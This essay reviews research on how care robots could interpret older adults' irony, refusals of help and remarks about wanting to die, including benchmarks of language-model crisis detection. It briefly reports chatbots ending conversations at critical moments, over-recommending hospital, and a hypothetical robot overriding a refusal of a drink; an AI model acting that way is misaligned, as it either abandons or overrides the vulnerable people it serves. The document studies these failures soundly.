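No test of spoken irony appears to use older speakers. The sarcasm tests use television performers, and Chen and colleagues know of no comparable collection of everyday talk. Luo and colleagues used synthetic voices. A high score on these tests would therefore be weak evidence that a robot would understand a dry remark from an 85-year-old with a weak voice.

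### Should the robot joke back?

Evidence on how older people understand irony suggests that a robot should be careful about answering a joke with a joke. Cui reviews studies in which older adults were more likely than younger ones to take sarcastic remarks literally, although they understood sincere remarks just as well. In a study that used videos, older adults were worse than younger people at recognising both sarcasm and teasing, and tended to think the sarcasm was friendlier.

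Older adults also rated non-literal criticism as kinder than younger adults did, but non-literal compliments as meaner. If a robot greets an older adult after a brisk walk with "You are so slow!", the person may take the friendly teasing as criticism, so "That was quick" would be safer.

A young designer and an older user may interpret a smile on a robot's screen differently. Cui describes how young people in China often use a particular smiling emoji sarcastically, while older people use it for a genuine smile. In Cui's experiments, the sender's age affected how sarcastic messages with this emoji seemed to younger adults, but not to older adults. Cui counted anyone over 40 as older, so this is weak evidence about people in their eighties.

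Older adults can also find indirect answers harder to follow, even without irony. In *Time course of indirect reply comprehension in the young and older adults* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), 20 older adults with an average age of 67 and 21 students read short dialogues while researchers recorded their brain activity. In one dialogue, someone asks whether the audience was satisfied and is told that completing a great speech is very difficult, which means no. The older adults were less accurate than the students on indirect replies like this.

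The recordings suggest why. The researchers measured the N400, a brain response that peaks about 400 milliseconds after a word and is larger when the word's meaning takes more work to process. In both groups, indirect replies produced a larger N400 than direct ones towards the end of the reply, but only the students showed this difference earlier. Feng and colleagues think the older adults had more difficulty building up the implied meaning as the reply unfolded. The two groups had similar education, though the older adults could hold fewer digits in mind. The study was small and used written dialogues, but its results favour direct answers. If someone asks whether lunch is ready, the robot should say "No, it'll be twenty minutes" rather than "The oven has only just gone on."

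How much difficulty older adults show with non-literal language depends partly on how researchers test them. Ceccato, Lecce and colleagues (2025), in *Aging and the Division of Labor of Theory of Mind Skills*, tested 201 people aged 54 to 93 and found that understanding of metaphors declined with age. They also cite an earlier experiment in which older adults were worse than younger ones at explaining metaphors, but both groups scored over 90% when they chose from a list of meanings.

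Mild cognitive impairment seems to make irony harder to follow. *Mental State Inferences Abilities Contribution to Verbal Irony Comprehension in Older Adults* (Gaudreau, Monetta and colleagues, 2015) found that 30 people with the condition were worse than 30 healthy older people at telling ironic remarks from sincere ones in short stories. Those with the condition also had more trouble working out what one person thinks another person thinks, which is often necessary for understanding irony. *Similar Theory of Mind Deficits in Community Dwelling Older Adults* (Tsentidou, Moraitou and Tsolaki, 2021) reported similar difficulties with sarcasm in older people who had no such diagnosis but were at risk of vascular disease. A robot therefore can't rely on a diagnosis to decide when to speak plainly.

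This doesn't contradict the finding that people with mild cognitive impairment often joke sarcastically with their carers, because making a familiar joke with someone you know well is different from interpreting a stranger's remark in a story.

The results for Alzheimer's disease conflict. Roncero and de Almeida (2014), in *The importance of being apt*, describe two studies in which patients watched actors say lines such as "Great movie, wasn't it?" both sincerely and sarcastically. The patients understood the sarcasm about as well as healthy people did. In a third study, patients choosing the meaning from a list picked the literal one more often than healthy older people or people with mild cognitive impairment did.

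Roncero and de Almeida suggest that the list may have caused the difficulty because it included a literal answer that patients had to reject. Research on idioms supports this. When patients matched an idiom to one of two pictures, they did no better than chance if the wrong picture showed the literal meaning, but chose correctly more often if it showed something else. Lists of meanings therefore seem to make figurative language look harder than it is for people with Alzheimer's disease. In the metaphor experiment, however, they hid an age difference among healthy adults.

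Patients could also use the actors' voices, faces and gestures in the videos as cues. A robot with an even voice and a fixed face provides far fewer cues, so someone who enjoys her daughter's sarcasm may still be puzzled by the robot's.

Humour also depends on trust. *Laughter and humor as complementary and alternative medicines for dementia patients*, a review, warns that a patient who doesn't trust the staff may find their humour insulting, and that jokes at a patient's expense can cause fear of humiliation. The Danish assistant was already taking away an empty plate when she joked that she didn't want to be kind. If a robot made the same joke before it moved, the woman it was helping might think it was refusing. The robot can be friendly about the fish without irony by saying, "Yes, fish again, I'm afraid."

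## Refused help: deciding whether "no" means no

Someone who turns down help may also mean something other than what they say. Suppose a care robot asks an older man whether he would like help with washing, and he answers, "No, don't trouble yourself." He might mean any of these things:

- He doesn't want help, or doesn't want a wash.
- He would like help but thinks it polite to refuse once, and expects the robot to offer again.
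- He would accept help after breakfast, or from his daughter, but not now or not from a machine.
- He hasn't understood the offer. He may think the robot means the laundry, or believe that he has already washed.

A care robot makes an over-literal error if it goes away for good when an older man refused help only to be polite, and an over-inferential error if it starts to undress him when he meant his refusal.

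Someone who refuses help by saying "Don't trouble yourself" is considering the helper's convenience and has not said whether they want the help. *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?* (2025) describes a care-home resident who showed this consideration even to a robot, not wanting to "burden" it too much. Such a person may sincerely prefer to manage alone, as some Swedish home-care users did when they declined services to spare the staff. But in some cultures, including Iran's, good manners can require people to decline an offer once or twice before accepting it.

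*Playful framings of social robots in dementia care* (Iversen, Persson and Redmalm, 2024) describes a resident of a Swedish care home, called Cristina, who turned down an invitation to join some people at a table, saying, "You don't want me there." When the caregiver invited her again, she came. Her first answer had been about what other people wanted. But when another resident asked if the robot dog on the table was hers, Cristina said she didn't answer such stupid questions. She had agreed to sit with the group but not to play with a robot. Iversen and colleagues warn that caregivers who treat resistance as temporary risk overriding a resident's choice not to take part.

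A robot has no good figures to draw on for how often a "no" is meant literally. *Iatrogenesis in the Context of Residential Dementia Care* describes the evidence on how residents express refusal as mainly anecdotal. The best recordings of refusals come from hospitals.

### Refusals on hospital wards

*When people living with dementia say 'no'* (O'Brien, Beeke and colleagues, 2020) is a study of 41 filmed routine encounters between 26 patients with dementia and 26 staff at a British hospital. Staff made more than 600 requests, such as for patients to stand up, take a drink or let a doctor listen to their chest. Patients refused something in 28 of the recordings, although people seldom refuse health workers outright.

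In nine encounters, patients refused in words without giving a reason, usually by saying "no". In six others they refused without speaking, for example by closing their mouth as a spoon approached or pulling their hand away from a needle. In 14 encounters, patients explained that they couldn't do what staff asked, didn't want to or saw no need. Sometimes they didn't respond, and neither the staff nor the researchers could tell whether they were refusing, were unable to answer or hadn't understood. A feeding robot that detected only the word "no" would treat both the closed mouth and the silence as consent.

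Most refusals came after staff asked as if they had only a limited right to make the request. A doctor asked one woman, "is it okay if I have a listen to your chest", and she said no. Patients agreed more readily when staff sounded entitled to ask and made the task seem small, with words like "just", "quick" and "try". When staff announced what they were about to do and added "is that alright?", patients agreed every time. Heinemann found a similar pattern in Denmark when older people were the ones asking for help. Those who asked as if they had a right to it met less resistance.

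O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a tentative request fails to show patients that the task matters, especially if they don't know why they are in hospital or who is speaking. Harwood, in *Why words matter*, a summary of the group's research, adds that polite phrasing makes it harder for people with dementia to work out what the speaker wants. "I was wondering if..." literally reports a thought. If a robot hedges its offers, a confused person has to infer what it means, as the robot does when people hint.

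The evidence for confident wording is weaker than it may seem. According to a plain-English summary from NIHR, the British public body that funded the study, phrases such as "I was wondering" increased refusals. But O'Brien and colleagues did not report how often each wording succeeded, and staff may have spoken more confidently to patients who were already cooperating. They also filmed no intimate care, such as bathing, though they did film a shave.

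One visit shows how a "no" can change. A nurse wanted a woman called Maureen to stand, to prevent pressure sores. The nurse said she was "just wondering" if she could help relieve some pressure on Maureen's bottom. After a second's pause, Maureen said no.

*Avoiding repair, maintaining face* (2021) analyses the same recordings and includes a later part of what appears to be the same visit. The nurse asked if she could stand Maureen up, "just for a moment". Maureen said it depended on "how big it is, how wide it is". It isn't clear what she meant, but the nurse treated this as a question about where Maureen would stand and told her it would be right there. Maureen said she wouldn't know until she started. The nurse suggested giving it a go, and after one more puzzling question, Maureen stood.

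Maureen may not have understood the first offer, which didn't mention standing. Once the nurse named the action and said how long it would take, Maureen asked about it instead of refusing. She never clearly agreed in words, but the nurse could see her beginning to move and could have stopped if Maureen had resisted. This was the only time in the recordings that a member of staff treated unclear talk as being about the task. A robot that routinely did this might lift someone who was still objecting.

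Asking people to repeat themselves was often no better. Staff struggled to understand patients in 25 of the 41 recordings, and "pardon?" rarely helped unless the patient had simply spoken too quietly. A robot would probably do better to ask a short question about one possible meaning, such as "Do you mean later?"

### When "no" answers a different question

Confident wording can fail if the person and the helper disagree about where they are. In *I want to get out… I’ve got a child at home*, Pilnick, O’Brien and colleagues (2025) analysed 53 encounters on four British hospital wards, concentrating on patients in distress. In one, a healthcare assistant told a woman, "we just need to walk you to the toilet". The woman said no, shook off the assistant's hand and said, "I don't want anybody now in my house." The assistant told her she was in hospital, and the woman said no three more times.

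In the recordings, correcting patients who were mistaken about where they were never settled this kind of disagreement. The woman was refusing to have strangers in what she thought was her home, which most people would think reasonable, and it wasn't clear that she was also refusing to go to the toilet.

Later in the same encounter, she was walking to the toilet with two assistants when she said she wouldn't go anywhere without her "little ted". They showed her that they had brought the toy. When they suggested leaving it outside the toilet, she said no, and they accepted that. A robot that recorded this as "refused the toilet" would have been wrong about what she refused and would have missed what she later accepted.

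Staff occasionally lied to get a patient to agree. One patient was reluctant to let staff put a tube into her vein and asked whether they had already done the other patients. They falsely said yes, and she let them go ahead. Pilnick and colleagues note that she was unlikely to find out. But her agreement doesn't show what she would have chosen if she had known the truth, so a robot shouldn't count agreement gained by lying as consent.

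Confused patients may also notice more than staff expect. Pilnick, Windeatt-Harrison and colleagues (2026) found in *Making sense of sense-making* that some patients who didn't know the time or place still pointed out when staff failed to answer a question or explain an action. If the man asks "What for?", the robot should answer him before it offers help again.

### Should the first "no" be final?

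The argument for stopping at once is that the man should keep control. If a robot may decide that "no" means "yes", he cannot refuse it in words. Sorell and Draper (2014), in *Robot carers, ethics, and older people*, put autonomy first among the purposes that a home-care robot should serve. *Ethical Aspects of the Use of Social Robots in Elderly Care* (2025), a review, quotes a warning by Sharkey and Sharkey that restraining people for their own safety "could be a slippery slope towards authoritarian robotics". Offering a wash twice is far from restraint, but blocking the bathroom door until he had washed would come close to it.

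The review also lists feeling pressured by a robot as an ethical concern. It cites a finding that older people with dementia didn't know how to switch off PARO, a robot seal with a switch hidden between its tail fins. Saying no may be the only way for someone to stop a robot they can't switch off or push away.

The law in England and Wales also gives a refusal considerable weight. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005:

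- Everyone must assume that an adult has capacity, meaning the ability to make the decision in question, unless someone establishes otherwise.
- Nobody may treat a person as unable to decide until all practicable steps to help them have failed.
- An unwise decision does not by itself show that a person lacks capacity.
- Anyone who acts for a person without capacity must act in that person's best interests and consider less restrictive options.

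To have capacity, a person must be able to understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, and communicate a decision. *Time, talk, and teamwork* describes how an experienced speech and language therapist judged whether people with dementia could consent to an interview. She considered their capacity during a telephone call, adapted how she communicated, and checked again just before the interview. Assessing capacity this way takes far more than hearing a yes or a no. *How to respond to resistiveness towards assistive technologies among persons with dementia* notes that competence often varies from task to task and over time, so a judgement about one decision may not hold for another.

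A robot can't make this judgement reliably, but under the Act it should assume by default that the man can refuse a wash, even if refusing seems unwise.

On the other side, O'Brien and colleagues argue that leaving important tasks undone can itself be neglect. Patients who refuse to move may get pressure sores, and those who refuse food and drink may die. A refusal can also rest on a mistake. One woman with her arm in plaster didn't see why a nurse wanted to look at it, because she didn't believe she had broken it. A robot that stopped for good whenever someone said no would fail both her and the man who was only being polite.

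The two sides have different people in mind. Sorell and Draper wrote about frail older people who have the capacity to make their own decisions, especially those living alone at home. All the patients in O'Brien and colleagues' study lacked the capacity to consent to taking part, though some may still have been able to decide whether to have a shave. A way of asking that suits a confused hospital patient could be patronising or manipulative towards someone who understands what they are refusing.

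The Act gives some support to both sides. The duty to help people decide is a good reason to explain an unclear offer again, and the presumption of capacity is a good reason to accept the answer. Neither permits a robot to wash someone who has said no.

*Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?* reports what residents, relatives and other groups thought a care-home robot should do when a resident refuses to go to therapy after it reminds them. All the groups agreed that autonomy should come before care, but every group except the residents wanted the robot to try to motivate the person before accepting the refusal. One relative said that the robot "should motivate but not decide". Although these were opinions about an imagined situation, designers should notice that the residents, whose refusals were at issue, did not ask for this encouragement.

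### Offering once more

After a refusal, a robot could reword its offer once, try again later, and then pass the matter to a person. The reworded offer should address the older adult's reason for refusing and still make it easy to say no: "It's no trouble. Would you like a warm flannel for your face, or shall I leave it?"

To see what a second offer might achieve, suppose that 200 people say "No, don't trouble yourself". In this invented example, each time the robot asks again, one in ten of those who meant it give in to avoid a fuss, and half of those who misunderstood the offer accept. Those who object to the time or the helper say so when asked again.

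| What "no" meant | People | Accept a second offer | Accept a third offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A real refusal | 100 | 10 | 9 |
| A polite first refusal | 50 | 50 | None left to ask |
| Not now, or not from a robot | 30 | 0 | Not asked |
| A misunderstanding | 20 | 10 | 5 |
| Total | 200 | 70 | 14 |

Of the 70 people who accept the second offer, 10 (one in seven) don't want the help. Of the 14 who accept a third, 9 (nearly two thirds) don't want it but have been worn down. A third offer would do better where custom calls for two polite refusals, so the robot needs to know something about the person's background.

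The wording of the second offer matters too. If the robot announced, "We're just going to have a quick wash, is that all right?", perhaps 40 of the people who meant no would give in instead of 10. The robot would then get 100 acceptances, 40 of them unwanted. Confident wording can increase agreement while making each "yes" weaker evidence of what the person wants. A nurse who speaks this way can watch the patient's face and use professional judgement, whereas a robot would be speaking with an authority it doesn't have.

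The hospital recordings give some support for trying again later. One man had refused a shave earlier in the morning. A different nurse then walked with him down the ward, told him they were going to use the bathroom for "a quick shave" and asked if that was all right. He said yes. But the time, the nurse and probably the wording had all changed, so we can't tell which change made the difference. A robot can change the time and the wording, but if a person objects to being washed by a machine, the robot has to offer a human helper.

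When an older adult refuses help, a care robot may need to change the care as well as the wording of its offer. NIHR's *Steps to better understanding resistant behaviours* reports that people with dementia usually resist because of how staff deliver care, not because of the diagnosis. Hospital staff often responded by repeating instructions, raising their voices or continuing with tasks the patient had already rejected. In *Rejection of Care in Hospitalized Persons Living With Dementia*, Shaw, Ward and colleagues (2021) observed 88 care encounters in an American hospital. Patients rejected care in almost half of them, and staff used at least some baby talk in nearly all. Earlier research had linked baby talk to rejection of care in nursing homes. If the bathroom is cold or the robot has been talking to the person like a child, rewording the offer won't solve the problem.

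If he still says no, the robot can pass the matter to a person, but this takes planning. *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants* (2024) describes a simulated robot that reminds residents to take their medicine. In the test case, a resident postpones the reminder once, then acknowledges it without taking the medicine. The robot can remind them again, and a care worker elsewhere reviews its records several times a week. That review might come soon enough for a missed wash, but would come much too late for some medicines.

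The person who takes over should preferably know him. *How do family carers and care-home staff manage refusals* (Backhouse, Jeon and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 12 care assistants and 20 family carers, and found that knowing the person was central to how they managed refusals of personal care. The robot can help by passing on his exact words. His daughter can learn much more from "He said 'Don't trouble yourself' at eight and 'Not from you' at ten" than from "He refused to wash".

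A human helper may not succeed either. Backhouse, Killett and colleagues (2024) state in *Reducing refusals of care through improved personal care interactions* that the best ways to reduce refusals are still unknown. If the man has capacity and lives alone, he may not want his daughter to hear that he hasn't washed. The robot could ask him in advance whom it may tell, what it may tell them, and whether he would like it to offer help a second time if he refuses.

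### Why the two errors are not equal

If the robot wrongly infers a refusal, the man misses a wash he wanted, but he can ask for it or the robot can offer again after lunch. If it wrongly infers consent, it undresses and touches a man who has told it not to, which can't be undone. He also learns that saying no to the robot doesn't work. Next time he may hit out at it or say nothing, and the robot could mistake his silence for agreement.

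Missed care can become more harmful than forced help as it accumulates, and a day without drinking matters more than a day without a wash. This creates a problem for a robot that only weighs expected losses. Suppose its designer counts forcing help on an unwilling man as a loss of 50 and missing a wash he wanted as a loss of 1. The robot would override his "no" if it put the probability that he really wanted the wash above 50/51, or about 0.98. If the help is a drink he badly needs, and missing it also counts as a loss of 50, the threshold falls to 0.5. The robot would then push a cup to the lips of a man who had refused it, even if it was only slightly more than 50% sure that he really wanted the drink.

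A designer can leave "carry on despite a refusal" out of the robot's possible actions. The more serious the possible harm, the sooner the robot should call someone. A refused wash can wait until the next visit, but if someone repeatedly refuses drinks or refuses a vital medicine, the robot may need to call a nurse straight away. The nurse can then find out whether the person understands the danger and, if they lack capacity, what would be in their best interests.

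The robot also has to stop if the person changes their mind after saying yes. It should stop if they pull their arm away, without waiting for the word "stop" as the BRIDGE arm does.

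## Remarks about wanting to die

A care robot can usually wait and offer again when someone refuses a wash. It may not have time to wait when an older woman says "I'm ready to go" or "This hip will be the death of me." Either remark could mean almost nothing, or it could be the only sign she gives that she is thinking of ending her life.

| Reading | "I'm ready to go" | "This hip will be the death of me" |
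|---|---|---|
| Idiom | She has her coat on and wants to leave | The hip is sore, or she is fed up with it |
| Dark joke | She has just seen the lunch menu | She is stuck in a low chair and laughing about it |
| Acceptance of death | She has had a long life and isn't afraid of its end | She expects the hip to shorten her life and has made her peace with that |
| Tiredness of life | She has had enough of days like this one | The pain has worn her out, and she sees little point in carrying on |
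| Passive wish to die | She hopes not to wake up tomorrow | She hopes she is right |
| Suicidal intention | She has decided to end her life | She is thinking of ending her life because of the pain |

The care-home robot that called a nurse whenever someone said "My leg hurts" would probably also call one about the woman's hip. The nurse might ease the pain without learning that she had been talking about her life.

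### Why the words seldom settle it

*Death and the Oldest Old* (Fleming, Farquhar and colleagues, 2016) draws on interviews about 42 people in Cambridge aged 95 to 101, usually with both the person and a relative or carer. Most felt ready to die, but they meant different things by it. One woman said she was ready to go, called herself "the lady in waiting" and wasn't afraid of dying. Another person wanted life to be over because they felt in the way. A third wished on some days that she weren't here and felt the complete opposite on others.

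A person who jokes about wanting to die may still be serious. One woman gave her granddaughter a long-life light bulb because she thought it wasn't worth keeping it herself, and her family told this as a funny story. When an interviewer asked how she was, she laughed, said "Lousy as usual", and added that she had nothing to live for. Her daughter believed she would accept an assisted death if someone offered her one. A robot that treated the light bulb story as only a joke would have missed the seriousness of what she said later.

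A wish to die can also vary over time, so a person who tells a care robot in March that all is well may feel differently in May. *Prevalence and characteristics of older adults with a persistent death wish* (Hartog, Zomers and colleagues, 2020) reports a survey of 21,294 Dutch people aged 55 and over. The survey identified 267 who had wished to die for at least a year and were not severely ill, and almost half of these said they found life worthwhile at the moment. *Lifelong versus not lifelong death wishes in older adults without severe illness* (Elzinga, Zomers and colleagues, 2022) reports that for 192 of the same 267 people, the wish to live was stronger in some periods and the wish to die in others.

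### Acceptance, a passive wish and a plan

Three states of mind call for different responses from a robot:

- **Acceptance:** the person is at ease with the thought of death but does not want to die.
- **A passive wish:** the person wants to die but has made no plans, taken no steps and is not seriously considering ending their life.
- **An active plan:** the person intends to end their life and has thought about how, or has begun to prepare.

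Acceptance of death seems to be common. In *Exploring the concept of a “friendly relationship to death” in geriatric patients* (2025), Raboti, Rösler and colleagues asked 99 patients (average age 82) in a German geriatric clinic whether they had a friendly relationship to death. About 70% agreed at least somewhat, and 29% agreed almost totally. Those who agreed were no more depressed, suicidal, frail or lonely than those who didn't. They were more likely to say their "hunger for life" was satisfied, but they did not expect less from life.

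This is a good reason not to treat every calm remark about death as a symptom. It is weaker evidence that such remarks are safe, because so few people in the sample were suicidal that the study could easily have missed a link. The researchers also used a single question of their own and excluded patients with marked cognitive impairment.

The terms for the other two states are less precise than they seem. *Understanding death wishes in later life* (Oude Voshaar and Marijnissen, 2026) has a category called "active death wish", which can include discussing the wish with others or drafting an advance directive, a document about future medical care. But a man who asks his robot to help him find an advance directive form may only be putting his affairs in order.

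People whose wish to die sounds passive can also be thinking about suicide. Of the 267 people in the Dutch survey, 188 described their wish as one for a natural death or for not waking up. But 135 of the 267 had seriously considered attempting suicide in the past year. Even if that included all 79 of the people who didn't describe their wish this way, it must also have included at least 56 of the 188 who did. A robot that stopped asking once it heard "I just hope I don't wake up" would miss people like them.

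Clinicians have trouble with these distinctions too. Raboti and colleagues note that it isn't always possible to tell a passive wish to die, or a feeling of having lived enough, from an intention to end one's life. Elzinga and colleagues point out that no generally accepted line separates a death wish from suicidal thinking. A robot that reported "passive death wish" as a finding would imply more certainty than a geriatrician often has. It would do better to pass on the person's exact words, along with what it asked and how they replied.

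### How common these wishes are

Mellqvist Fässberg, Östling and colleagues (2014), in *Functional disability and death wishes in older Europeans*, pooled 11 studies with 15,890 people aged 65 and over. Of these, 6% reported a death wish, but the figure ranged from 3% in Amsterdam and Zaragoza to 27% in Munich. The Munich participants were all at least 85, which may explain part of the gap. Age can't explain all of it, because the Reykjavik participants were about as old and 5% of them reported a death wish. The questions also differed between studies, and the pooled measure counts a passing wish to be dead and a thought of suicide as the same.

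Death wishes may well be more common than average among the people most likely to have a care robot. In the pooled data, people who felt lonely had nearly four times the odds of reporting a death wish, and those with the most difficulty in daily activities had about three times the odds. Both links weakened but remained after the researchers adjusted for symptoms of depression. Oude Voshaar and Marijnissen list a study of 35,734 older adults assessed for home support or long-term care, in which 9.5% had death wishes.

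Suicidal intentions are much rarer. In the Dutch survey, 1.25% of respondents had a persistent death wish without severe illness, and 0.17% had an active death wish that they described as a wish to end their lives. The figure for all older people is probably higher, since the survey left out those who were severely ill or severely depressed. Still, most people who talk to a robot about death will not be planning to end their lives.

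### What each mistake costs

If a robot treats a suicidal remark as a figure of speech, the person may die. The robot may also be the only one to have heard the remark. In the Dutch survey, 103 of the 267 people with a persistent death wish had not discussed it with anyone, and only 77 had told a doctor or another health professional.

An unnecessary alarm can waste a nurse's time, and it can also make an older person less willing to talk about wanting to die. Oude Voshaar and Marijnissen found that older people often hold back from disclosing such thoughts because they fear involuntary psychiatric intervention, stigma or not being taken seriously. If the woman with the bad hip makes her usual joke and a stranger comes to ask whether she intends to kill herself, she may stop joking around the robot. She may then say nothing to it if she later becomes suicidal.

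If a robot reads too much into a remark about wanting to die, the person may become more guarded. The robot can then take a later remark too literally, or the person may stop mentioning the subject. The evidence for this concerns talking to clinicians. People might speak more freely to a machine, or less freely once they learn that it reports what they say.

Ohnsorge, Rehmann-Sutter and colleagues (2019), in *Wishes to die at the end of life and subjective experience*, interviewed 62 patients in palliative care, 11 of them frail older people, along with relatives and staff. They argue that avoiding the subject of wanting to die can leave patients isolated and their needs unmet, and that staff should regularly give them the chance to talk about it. For frail older people, the wish to die often began with a move into a care home or the loss of an important relationship or ability. A robot that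 knows about a recent move or bereavement has more reason to ask what a person means by "ready to go".

### What detectors catch and what they get wrong

Software can catch nearly every risky remark if its designers accept enough false positives. In a 2026 study, five clinicians labelled 200 segments of real conversations with a mental-health chatbot. Researchers then gave one language model five prompts, each designed to make it more sensitive than the last. The model missed 87% of risky segments with the first prompt, 1.1% with the fourth and none with the fifth, but false positives rose as misses fell. Many of the model's errors were on segments the clinicians had disagreed about, where no detector could have matched all five.

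Exaggerated remarks, such as "This hip will be the death of me," are a particular problem. *Copewell* (2026) describes a support system that flagged every high-risk case in a set of 30 test scenarios but scored only 68% on exaggerated remarks made in frustration, because it tended to treat them as crises. In *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* (2026), two methods of checking chatbot conversations had false crisis alarm rates of 28.4% and 48.1%.

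Models not set up as detectors can err the other way and miss such remarks. *InvisibleBench* (2025) tested four general-purpose models on conversations with people who care for a relative. On average, the models recognised 36.9% of explicit crisis statements but only 13.8% of masked ones, such as "don't know how much longer". The best model recognised 31.2% of the masked statements. These were 2025 models and an AI judge scored them, so the exact figures matter less than the gap between explicit and masked statements.

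The speaker's age may also matter. Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions*, ran four language models through 2,160 invented scenarios about suicide, depression, psychosis and other dangers. Another model judged whether each reply made things better or worse. The odds of a helpful reply were 23.5% lower for elderly users than for younger adults. If 60 in 100 replies to younger adults were helpful, about 53 in 100 replies to elderly users would be.

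GPT-5 wrote the messages for these simulated users, so the result partly reflects how a model portrays an older person in distress. Age, sex and income together accounted for only about 3% of the variation, far less than the choice of model, the type of danger and how far it had developed. The finding about early signs may be more useful to robot designers. GPT-5, the best of the four models, gave a helpful reply 76% of the time at the first stage of a crisis and 93% at the fourth. Remarks like "I'm ready to go" belong to the early stages, though they may not signal a crisis at all.

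### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose that care robots hear 20,000 remarks about death in a year, each from a different person, and that 100 of the speakers (0.5%) intend to end their lives. If a detector catches a share r of the true cases and wrongly flags a share f of the others, and b is the share of remarks that are true cases, then the share of its alarms that are true is:

r × b / (r × b + f × (1 − b))

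The table compares three imaginary detectors.

| Detector | True cases caught | True cases missed | False alarms | Alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 99%, wrongly flags 20% | 99 | 1 | 3,980 | 2.4% |
| Catches 80%, wrongly flags 5% | 80 | 20 | 995 | 7.4% |
| Catches 99%, wrongly flags 1% | 99 | 1 | 199 | 33% |

The first detector misses almost nobody, but about 40 of every 41 alarms are false. Even with the third, which is far more accurate than the checking methods above, two out of three alarms are false. This happens because so few of the speakers are suicidal. If 5% of them were suicidal instead of 0.5%, about 21% of the first detector's alarms would be true.

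Something similar happens in real conversations. *Beyond Simulations* examined 20,000 sessions with Ash, a mental-health chatbot, and an AI judge flagged 800 of them for possible suicidal thoughts or self-harm. According to MindSite News' *Chatbot Safety* (2026), Ash's own safety software had already caught 456 of these. Clinicians reviewed the other 344 and confirmed 80, so more than three quarters of the judge's additional flags were false. People who use a mental-health chatbot are presumably more likely to be suicidal than people who use a home robot, so an even larger share of a home robot's flags could be false.

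Is the more sensitive detector still the better choice? *aipsy-judge* (2026) found that AI judges flagged more crises than a psychologist did, and argues that a screening tool should err in this direction. A missed crisis may lead to a death, whereas a false alarm means that someone has to take a second look. In the table, the first detector catches 19 more people than the second but raises 2,985 more false alarms, or about 157 for each extra person caught.

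Whether that trade-off is acceptable depends on what happens after an alarm. If the robot only asks a gentle question, 157 questions to find one suicidal person seems justified. If each alarm brings a nurse to the door, the more sensitive detector may not even save more lives. Suppose fear of the alarms keeps 20 of the 100 people silent. The more sensitive detector would then catch 79 of the remaining 80, while the less sensitive one would catch 80 of the 100 if its alarms silenced nobody.

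### Asking before raising the alarm

A robot can therefore use a very sensitive detector to decide when to ask and a much stricter test to decide when to call someone.

Suppose the robot asks a plain question after each of the first detector's 4,079 alarms. If 80% of the people who intend to end their lives say so, and 2% of the others give answers that also seem to call for urgent help, the robot makes 159 urgent calls, 79 of them for people in danger. The other 20 people in danger have told it they are fine. *Artificial Intelligence for Management of Major Depression* warns that patients may not answer direct questions about suicide truthfully. A "no" should lower the robot's estimate of the risk, but not to zero, especially if the woman has been giving away her things or has stopped eating.

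Asking about suicide doesn't seem to put the idea into people's heads. Hartog and colleagues cite research in which such questions did not make people more suicidal, though presumably people, not robots, asked them. The question should also be easy to answer honestly. "When you say you're ready to go, do you mean you'd like to die?" is better than "You're not thinking of doing anything silly, are you?", which pushes an agreeable person towards "no".

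Noticing a remark about wanting to die and asking about it seem to be separate skills, and chatbots often don't ask. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, clinicians rated 90 conversations between chatbots and simulated users. In 1.5% of ratings, they seriously faulted the chatbot for failing to notice possible risk, but in 53.3% they did so for failing to find out whether the user was having suicidal thoughts or was currently unsafe.

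*They Infer What You Meant* (Kwon, 2026) offers a possible explanation. Kwon studied how six small open models replied to people who shared something they had made and wanted either recognition or criticism. A simple classifier applied to each model's internal activity identified perfectly which of the two the person wanted. Yet when people wanted recognition, three of the models gave it only 57 to 65% of the time and otherwise offered feedback. A vague instruction to consider what the person was looking for lowered one model's rate from 65% to 45%, while an explicit instruction raised it to 93%.

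The messages were invented and weren't about dying, and larger models may behave differently, so this evidence is only suggestive. But it gives designers a reason to write "ask what the person means" in a robot's instructions instead of "be sensitive to how the person feels".

The robot's response could then depend on what it learns:

| What the robot learns | What it does |
|---|---|
| The remark was about her coat or her hip | Helps with the coat or the hip |
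| She accepts death but doesn't want to die | Listens, and offers to arrange a talk with someone she trusts |
| She wishes to die but reports no plan | Asks whether she is thinking of ending her life, keeps talking, and tells her whom it will inform that day |
| She won't say, or the answer is unclear | Tells her that it is concerned and whom it will inform that day |
| She has a plan or the means, or is in immediate danger | Calls a person at once, tells her so, and stays with her until help comes |

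When an older woman grumbles that her hip makes her want to die, the robot should first ask whether the hip is worse today. If it asked about suicide every time she grumbled, she would tire of the question and soon answer it without thinking. But if she says she can't face another winter of this, the robot has good reason to ask what she means.

The middle rows are the hardest to get right. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, a 2026 review, found that chatbots agreed adequately with clinical benchmarks when risk was very low or very high, but failed at intermediate levels. In one study it covers, GPT-4o recommended hospital for every veteran, however acute the case. The robot should therefore let a trained person judge how serious a wish to die is, and should not ask for details of a plan once it knows there is one.

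Sentio's *Are Large Language Models Clinically Safe in Mental Health Crises?* compared six models and found that only two consistently invited the user to keep talking. Continuing the conversation might help the person feel supported until someone arrives, but a system that can't keep anyone safe may do better to stop and insist on human help. Sentio concludes that researchers don't yet know which approach is safer. *Barriers and Facilitators to the Use of Large Language Model-Based Conversational Agents* cites a study in which safety rules harmed users by ending conversations at critical moments. A care robot can both call a nurse and keep talking with the person until the nurse arrives.

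If the robot tells the woman whom it will inform, she may take back what she said or say no more. Reporting her secretly would avoid this only until she found out. Someone who already fears losing control over her life would then have a reason never to confide in the robot again. As with refused help, the robot can ask her beforehand whom it may tell. But it must never promise to keep a secret, because it will have to break that promise if she says she has a plan to end her life.

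The instruction to "call a person at once" also depends on someone answering. A nurse may come within two minutes in a care home at midday. In a private flat at three in the morning, the robot needs a number that someone is expected to answer, a second number in case they don't, and the emergency services if neither answers.
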